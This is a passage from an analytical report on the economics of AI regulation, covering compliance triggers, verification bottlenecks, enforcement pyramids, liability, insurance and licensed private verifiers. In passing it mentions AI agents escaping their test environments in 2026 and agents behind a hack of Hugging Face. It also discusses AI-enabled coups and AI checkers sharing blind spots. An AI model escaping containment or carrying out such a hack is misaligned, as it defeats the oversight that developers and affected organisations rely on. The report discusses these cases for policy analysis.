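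Their most original proposal is an "automatability trigger", under which a law takes effect only once AI can cheaply do the work of complying with it. In their example, a law would penalise anyone who exports a model without permission if it greatly helps an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Testing a model for this ability currently takes human experts, whom a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The law would take effect a month after the US commerce secretary found that an automated test existed with false-positive and false-negative rates of no more than 1% each and a cost of no more than $10,000 per model.

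A trigger of this kind limits how much any firm has to spend on compliance, whereas a compute threshold is only meant to ensure that the firms that have to spend it are rich. The trigger would also give software companies reason to expect a market for such a test. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the obvious risk that models able to help make a pathogen will arrive before the automated test does, in which case the law would not yet be in effect when it was most needed. A legislature that worries more about acting too late than too early should probably not use such a trigger for this kind of danger.

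A cheap and accurate test would also be easy to game. Suppose a developer makes 100 slightly different versions of a dangerous model and tests each one. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one version passed would be

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%,$$

at a cost of $1 million. Versions of one model will tend to get the same verdict, so the real chance would be lower, but the regulator would still need to limit repeat attempts. O'Keefe and Frazier mention a nastier possibility, in which someone uses the test's verdicts as a reward to train a model to be better at making pathogens.

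Their evidence that AI already lowers compliance costs is limited. Compliance staff say that AI helps them, and many companies sell tools that they claim can automate the work, though O'Keefe and Frazier warn that sellers have a reason to exaggerate. The larger savings are predictions, and they would go mainly to firms. Regulators would still have to check whether firms' reports are true, even if AI made them cheaper to write.

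### Cheap work, expensive checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking to become the bottleneck. In their model, the cost of getting a machine to do a measurable task keeps falling as computers improve, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. The gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

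Suppose a regulator has 20 experts who can each check 50 safety reports a year, enough to cover 1,000 firms that file one report each. If AI makes reports nearly free to write and the legislature asks each firm for ten, the experts can check only a tenth of them. The reports may also become less informative. A firm whose engineers had to spend months writing a convincing safety plan probably learned something about its factory, but a firm that gets the plan from an AI agent in an afternoon may not have read it.

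Catalini and colleagues call using AI to check AI systems a tempting shortcut that produces false confidence, because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. They add that AI could reduce the future supply of human checkers by taking over the junior work through which people become experts. Firms would still find it profitable to use unverified systems, because the firms keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

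Catalini and colleagues support this with a theoretical model and hardly any data, and their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that verification needs people. Computers can often do it instead. They can check a sum or a formal proof far faster than a person can, and EPA's software checks millions of hourly readings. But EPA's software can only find figures that are inconsistent or implausible. To find out whether a plausible figure is true, someone has to put a second instrument in the chimney. AI will probably make software checks very cheap and reduce the cost of physical checks by less, at least until robots can do the site visits.

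AI could make enforcement cheaper or more expensive. In the model with 1,000 firms, the cost of deterrence rose with the price of an inspection and fell with the share of breaches it found. Suppose AI cuts the price of an inspection to a tenth. If firms also use AI to hide breaches and the share found drops by half, enforcement costs a fifth as much as before. If the share drops to a twentieth of what it was, enforcement costs twice as much. Nobody has measured either change, and both will surely differ between industries. Regulators probably gain most where they have data that firms cannot alter even with AI, such as satellite images or bank records, since AI can search these more thoroughly.

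O'Keefe and Frazier partly agree with this. They write that automated compliance works best if regulators also automate some of their work. They want preferential treatment only for firms that have not manipulated the software or fed it false information, which someone would still have to check.

### If control became too cheap

The high cost of control also limits what governments can do to their citizens. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 people in the country, and still could not read every letter or listen to every call. A language model can read messages for a tiny fraction of what a human reader costs, so a government that already collects its citizens' messages could check every one for signs of disloyalty.

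Some evidence suggests that cheaper surveillance works as its buyers intend. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after protests, and that places that had bought more had less unrest afterwards. This evidence is limited to street cameras, and the idea that AI could make an oppressive government permanent is still a forecast.

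AI might also remove the control loss between levels of a hierarchy. A thousand copies of the same AI inspector would all receive the same instruction, with no regional offices to interpret it differently. That could help a regulator of chemical plants, but some control loss comes from officials refusing to carry out orders they think are wrong. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a leader who could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would no longer need many people's cooperation, a need that has often stopped seizures of power.

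This argument assumes that AI systems will do what their owners want. Some people expect this because developers can choose everything a model sees, rerun an experiment on an identical copy and alter the model's internal workings, which employers can't do with staff. Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environments suggest that developers have not yet used these advantages to make AI reliably obedient. If they never do, cheap control by AI would be dangerous for a different reason, because the government wouldn't fully control the AI either.

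Rules for AI can concentrate power or spread it. A pause on all the leading developers would let smaller ones catch up, while a pause on only half of them would help the other half pull ahead. Cheaper compliance should help small companies, which struggle most with fixed costs. Trained models are also cheap to run, which can give ordinary people skills that only large organisations could once hire.

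Cheap enforcement would also change the effect of existing laws. Legislatures have passed many rules, such as low speed limits on empty roads, on the unspoken understanding that the police would enforce them only occasionally. If software could detect every breach, people would face a much stricter law without anyone voting for it. A legislature could respond by relaxing such rules, or by keeping some steps deliberately slow, for example by requiring a human judge to approve each search.

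## What makes firms comply besides checks and penalties?

The economist Winston Harrington pointed out in 1988 that American firms obeyed environmental law much of the time, even though the EPA rarely pursued the violators it found and those it did pursue faced small penalties compared with the cost of obeying. Under the deterrence model, such weak enforcement should have produced little compliance. If something besides inspections and fines makes firms comply, regulators may be able to govern more of them than their budgets would otherwise allow.

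### Harrington's puzzle

Harrington's own explanation was that an agency can get more out of small fines by keeping track of each firm's record. Suppose it costs a firm $10,000 a year to obey a rule, and the fine for breaking it is $24,000. The agency keeps two lists:

- A firm on the good list has a one-in-ten chance of an inspection each year. If it fails, it pays nothing but moves to the bad list.
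- A firm on the bad list has a one-in-four chance of an inspection each year. If it fails, it pays the fine. It returns to the good list after passing three inspections.

A firm that always cheats ends up on the bad list permanently and pays an average of $6,000 a year, which is still less than always obeying would cost. It spends even less, about $5,500 a year on average, if it cheats while on the good list, for about 10 years, and obeys while on the bad list, for about 12. The firm therefore obeys more than half the time, although inspectors visit only once every five or six years and never collect a fine. If the agency spread the same visits evenly, cheating would cost the firm an average of about $4,400 a year, and it would never obey.

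In *Experimental study of Compliance and leverage*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had laboratory participants move between two such groups and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. But the EPA does single out repeat violators of the Clean Air Act for closer scrutiny and higher fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated that ending this practice without raising fines overall would increase the damage from pollution by 164%. The figure comes from a simulation, but it suggests that an agency that looks lenient on average may still strongly deter the firms it is watching.

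An agency can also tolerate violations at one site in exchange for compliance at another, as *Regulatory Dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) proposes. Suppose a company has two plants, and at each one complying costs $10,000 while violating the rules brings an expected fine of $8,000. The company violates the rules at both and expects to pay $16,000. If the agency offers to ignore one plant as long as the other complies, the company can pay only $10,000, so it complies at one plant instead of none.

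Inspectors in Norway visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they caught, yet serious violations were fairly rare. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) mostly resolves this puzzle by separating minor violations from serious ones. Minor violations, which the authorities barely punished, were common. Firms avoided serious violations, for which they faced a credible threat of harsh punishment. This is roughly what the deterrence model predicts.

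A single fine can also influence firms that never receive one. In the 2005 published version of their 2002 study of water pollution from American pulp and paper mills, Shimshack and Ward found that one extra fine cut violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) found that firm size also matters, with plants owned by larger firms responding less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions.

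### Reputation, habit and cheaper rules

All of those explanations still depend on enforcement. Reputation might not, if customers and investors punish polluters themselves. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly measured how far share prices fell when companies got into trouble for pollution. The losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so damage to reputation explained little of the fall. For companies that falsified their accounts, however, Karpoff, Lee and Martin estimated in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) that the loss of reputation was more than seven times the legal penalties. Investors stop trusting a company that has lied to them, whereas pollution mostly harms people who don't do business with the polluter. An AI developer's reputation should therefore suffer more when its product fails customers than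 when it helps a customer harm somebody else.

Many firms also seem to obey out of habit or conviction. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) surveyed 233 American firms, and 63% said they had taken some step to comply after hearing about a case against another firm. But most were already complying for other reasons. They took the news mainly as reassurance that obeying was not foolish and as a reminder to check their own routines. If so, occasional punishment supports a norm of compliance even when it frightens nobody, and the norm could weaken if punishment stopped.

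Firms may gain less from cheating than economists assume, because complying may cost less than forecast. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared forecasts with results for 28 rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because forecasts of the cost per unit of improvement were often about right. Total costs were lower than forecast partly because the rules achieved less than expected, and one reason was that some firms had not complied.

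### Fines and controls that backfire

A penalty can weaken other reasons to behave well. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay after closing time. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups, which averaged about eight a week at each centre. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four made no change. Late pick-ups at the six centres roughly doubled, and they did not fall when the centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

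Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine let them pay for the extra time. Or they may not have known what would happen if they were late, and then learned that the worst consequence was a $3 charge. Either would explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

A French city got the opposite result when it fined late parents. It involved parents in the planning and justified the policy by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than by its cost. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. With so many differences, it is hard to say which one mattered, but the city's result shows that fines need not backfire. The original experiment also fined parents at only six centres, and the fine was very small.

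*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports a similar effect in a laboratory game. A student playing a worker received 120 points and could give some to a student playing the employer, who received two points for each one given. Before the worker chose, the employer could require a minimum. When employers could require 10 points, workers gave an average of 23.0 to those who set no minimum and 17.5 to those who did. When the minimum was 5, the averages were 25.1 and 12.2. Most employers chose not to set a minimum, which suggests they expected this.

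Later experiments found a much weaker effect. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the game three times with 364 people. Some workers held back when employers controlled them, but usually not by much, and the results largely conflicted with the original ones. When the same people answered a questionnaire about imaginary jobs, their answers resembled those in the original study, so people may resent control more when they imagine it than when they experience it.

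*Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2007) found that the hidden costs of control were lower when a minimum requirement was not aimed at one particular worker, or when it protected something the employer already owned. Laws usually apply to a whole industry and often protect other people, so they should cause less resentment than controls an employer imposes out of distrust.

These results apply only partly to firms. Shareholders feel no guilt about a breach they have never heard of, and companies are used to treating charges as prices, which is how an emissions tax is meant to work. But individuals, often with professional pride, decide whether to report a fault or adjust a reading. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the danger is greatest where a regulator relies on careful work it cannot measure. For instance, a small fine for late incident reports might lead an AI company's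 engineers to leave reporting to the lawyers.

### Does it help if people think the rules are fair?

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and about half of them again a year later, asking about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate, meaning they felt obliged to obey them, reported breaking the law less often. This held even after allowing for how likely they thought they were to get caught, which seemed to matter less. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether they had been treated fairly than on whether they had won their case.

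Tyler relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and law-abiding people may think better of the police. Nagin and Telep (2017) reviewed later research in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* and found that studies often linked perceived fair treatment to obeying the law, but that none had convincingly shown that fairer treatment causes people to obey.

Evidence on businesses is thinner. Winter and May (2001) surveyed Danish farmers for *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* and found that a sense of duty and the opinion of others mattered about as much as the farmers' calculations of cost and risk. Knowing the rules also mattered. Farmers resemble Tyler's Chicago residents much more than multinational companies do, but explaining a rule clearly is cheap and helps with both farmers and multinationals.

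### Persuasion with a penalty behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite combined persuasion and punishment in an enforcement pyramid. The regulator begins at the wide base by explaining the rule and asking the firm to fix the problem. If the firm refuses, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a civil fine, then criminal prosecution, and finally the loss of its licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

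The saving can be very large. Suppose 1,000 firms are breaking a rule, and at each stage four fifths of the remaining firms comply.

| Stage | Firms that reach it | Cost per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit and advice | 1,000 | $2,000 | $2 million |
| Formal warning | 200 | $5,000 | $1 million |
| Civil fine | 40 | $100,000 | $4 million |
| Prosecution | 8 | $500,000 | $4 million |

The total is $11 million, while prosecuting everyone would cost $500 million. But firms give in early only because they expect something worse later. If they know the agency can't afford a single prosecution, a fined firm has less reason to change its ways, a warned firm has less reason to heed the warning, and so on down to the friendly visit. The steps in between also matter, because a regulator whose only penalty is to close the largest employer in town will probably never use it, and the firm knows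 that.

The pyramid depends on the regulator being able to tell whether a firm has really fixed the problem. A firm can game it by cooperating just enough to stay at the bottom, where delay carries little penalty. Escalating also takes time, which is a serious drawback when the first breach could be a disaster.

Tests of responsive regulation have produced mixed results. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) found that Australian nursing homes improved more when their managers felt that inspectors had trusted them, though inspectors may have trusted the homes that were going to improve anyway. *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) found that Australia's competition authority seldom treated the businesses it investigated quite as the theory recommends, and that the benefits were modest when it did. The EU's AI Office now provides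 another test, because it spent a year working cooperatively with model developers before it could fine them.

### Liability for harm

A government can also let people do as they like and make them pay for any harm. Nobody has to inspect a company that hurts no one, and the victims bring the cases. But investigating a harm afterwards is more difficult than checking beforehand, because the victim has to find out who caused it and prove it, and under a negligence rule a court must also decide whether the company was careless.

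Liability, like fines, is weak against judgment-proof firms, which could not pay the damages a court might award. A small start-up that could never pay for a disaster has too little reason to spend money preventing one.

Large companies can put themselves in the same position by moving dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) found that after a US Supreme Court decision gave some parent companies better protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs, those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%. This was apparently because the firms invested less in pollution control.

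Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. If an accident that did $1 million of damage had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 billion, the developer would pay a further $100 million. The company might still be in business to pay that, but the court would need to estimate the one-in-a-thousand chance, and each side would hire experts to dispute the estimate.

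The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for harm from defective software, including AI systems, even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, according to the Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it to sue over a hack. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. They also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, according to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*. This liability adds to compliance rules more than it replaces them. A developer could still game it by keeping fewer records or running fewer tests, because courts can only order disclosure of evidence that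 exists.

National governments have been slow to put the directive into law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June 2026. In Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, the government had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

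In the United States, members of Congress from both parties have proposed liability laws for AI, but none had passed by early December 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would let people sue developers for negligence and, in some cases, without proof of fault. It would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which developers could otherwise use to avoid being sued successfully (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). A bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a duty of care with a government power to stop a release, so its drafters evidently did not want to rely on lawsuits alone.

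### Compulsory insurance

If firms must carry insurance, a victim can collect even when the firm has no money. The insurer also has a reason to check its customers, because it pays for their accidents. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, began in 1894 when an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment that was burning down buildings (*Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?*, The Korea Times, 2026).

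Texas provides some evidence that compulsory cover works. The state required oil and gas producers to post a bond or show other financial backing. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Boomhower found that small producers then did less environmental damage and produced less oil and gas. Large producers, which already had assets to lose, hardly changed their output.

Insurance premiums give firms a reason to be careful only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones. Suppose a careful AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million claim, and a careless one has a 3% chance. If premiums only covered expected claims, the careful developer would pay $5 million a year and the careless one $15 million, so the careless one could save $10 million a year on premiums by becoming careful. If the insurer can't tell them apart and has equal numbers of each, it charges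 both $10 million, and neither can lower its premium by being careful. A developer might then take fewer precautions than it would without insurance, because the insurer pays for accidents.

Insurers have decades of data on house fires but almost none on AI disasters. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. By contrast, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, sells cover for AI agents that meet its own safety standard. Like regulators, such an insurer has to design tests that firms can't easily game.

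The state must still check that every firm is insured, that the policy covers the harm in question, and that the insurer could pay. Otherwise, firms will look for the cheapest policy, which may come from an insurer that asks few questions or excludes the most dangerous uses. No private insurer could cover a catastrophe that costs trillions, so insurers have no financial reason to prevent losses above their policy limits.

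### Licensed private regulators

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators work out how to achieve it, and the government licenses those whose methods seem good enough. Every company in the industry must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one. The regulators compete on price and convenience, and the threat of losing their licences is meant to stop them from competing on leniency.

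With private regulators, the government might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Private regulators could also pay higher salaries than an agency and sell the same service in several countries, even if each country set its own targets. Clark works for Anthropic, which these regulators would oversee, though the proposal would give Anthropic less freedom than it has when it writes its own safety rules.

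Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a private regulator may help its customers cheat in order to keep their business, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The law shielded those agencies from liability for their mistakes, and the government did not formally oversee them. The government must therefore measure outcomes itself. It could take random samples of a bank's transactions to look for money laundering and trace any excess laundering back to the bank's regulator.

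Comparing regulators by how often harm occurs works much better for common harms than for rare ones. Suppose two regulators each oversee 100 companies, and each company's chance of a serious accident in a given year is 1% under the strict regulator and 2% under the lenient one. The strict regulator's companies will still have two or more accidents in about a quarter of years, and the lenient regulator's companies will have at most one in about 40% of years. It could take a decade or more to tell the regulators apart with much confidence. If the harm were instead money laundering, in 1% of transactions under the strict regulator and 2% under the lenient one, a single sample of 10,000 transactions from each regulator's banks would probably be enough.

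For something like an AI-assisted biological attack, the government could not wait for outcomes. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a panel of experts should judge whether a private regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is safe. The panel would again face the difficulty of knowing whether a test measures the right thing. Private regulators may also have too few customers. If five companies make the most advanced models and three regulators share them, each regulator would have one or two clients and could hardly afford to lose one.

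Regulators can also make themselves look good by accepting only safe companies as customers. A government could adjust for risk, as it would when judging a hospital that treats very sick patients, but then it would need its own estimate of how dangerous each company was.

### What American lawmakers have taken from the idea

California adopted a similar but voluntary scheme in September 2026. Under SB 813, the state will designate expert organisations to verify AI systems, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A companion law requires auditors who check compliance with the state's AI laws to register from 2029 and bars them from auditing their own earlier work. Neither law requires AI companies to hire a verifier or an auditor.

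The main incentive is some help in court. An early version of SB 813 would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the outcome of a lawsuit. This gives companies less reason to buy an audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient auditor. Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot scheme in May that similarly lets a product's verification serve as supporting evidence in court, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the idea.

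Illinois went further by requiring the largest AI developers there to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, of whether they followed their own safety plans. But the Korea Times opinion piece points out that the law creates no licence for auditors and no body to discipline bad ones. Accounting firms know how to audit but have little expertise in advanced AI, while the specialists who have it often have research ties to the developers.

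The closest federal proposal to regulatory markets is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The Commerce Department would license verifiers and could revoke the licences of those whose work proved poor. amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* notes that only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire a verifier. Government auditors would examine the market every year for a shortage of verifiers or a lack of independence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

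A verifier's independence could be expensive. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack used $400,000 worth of AI computing, and OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the hack, paid for it. A verifier that had to buy the computing itself would need government money or large fees from its clients.
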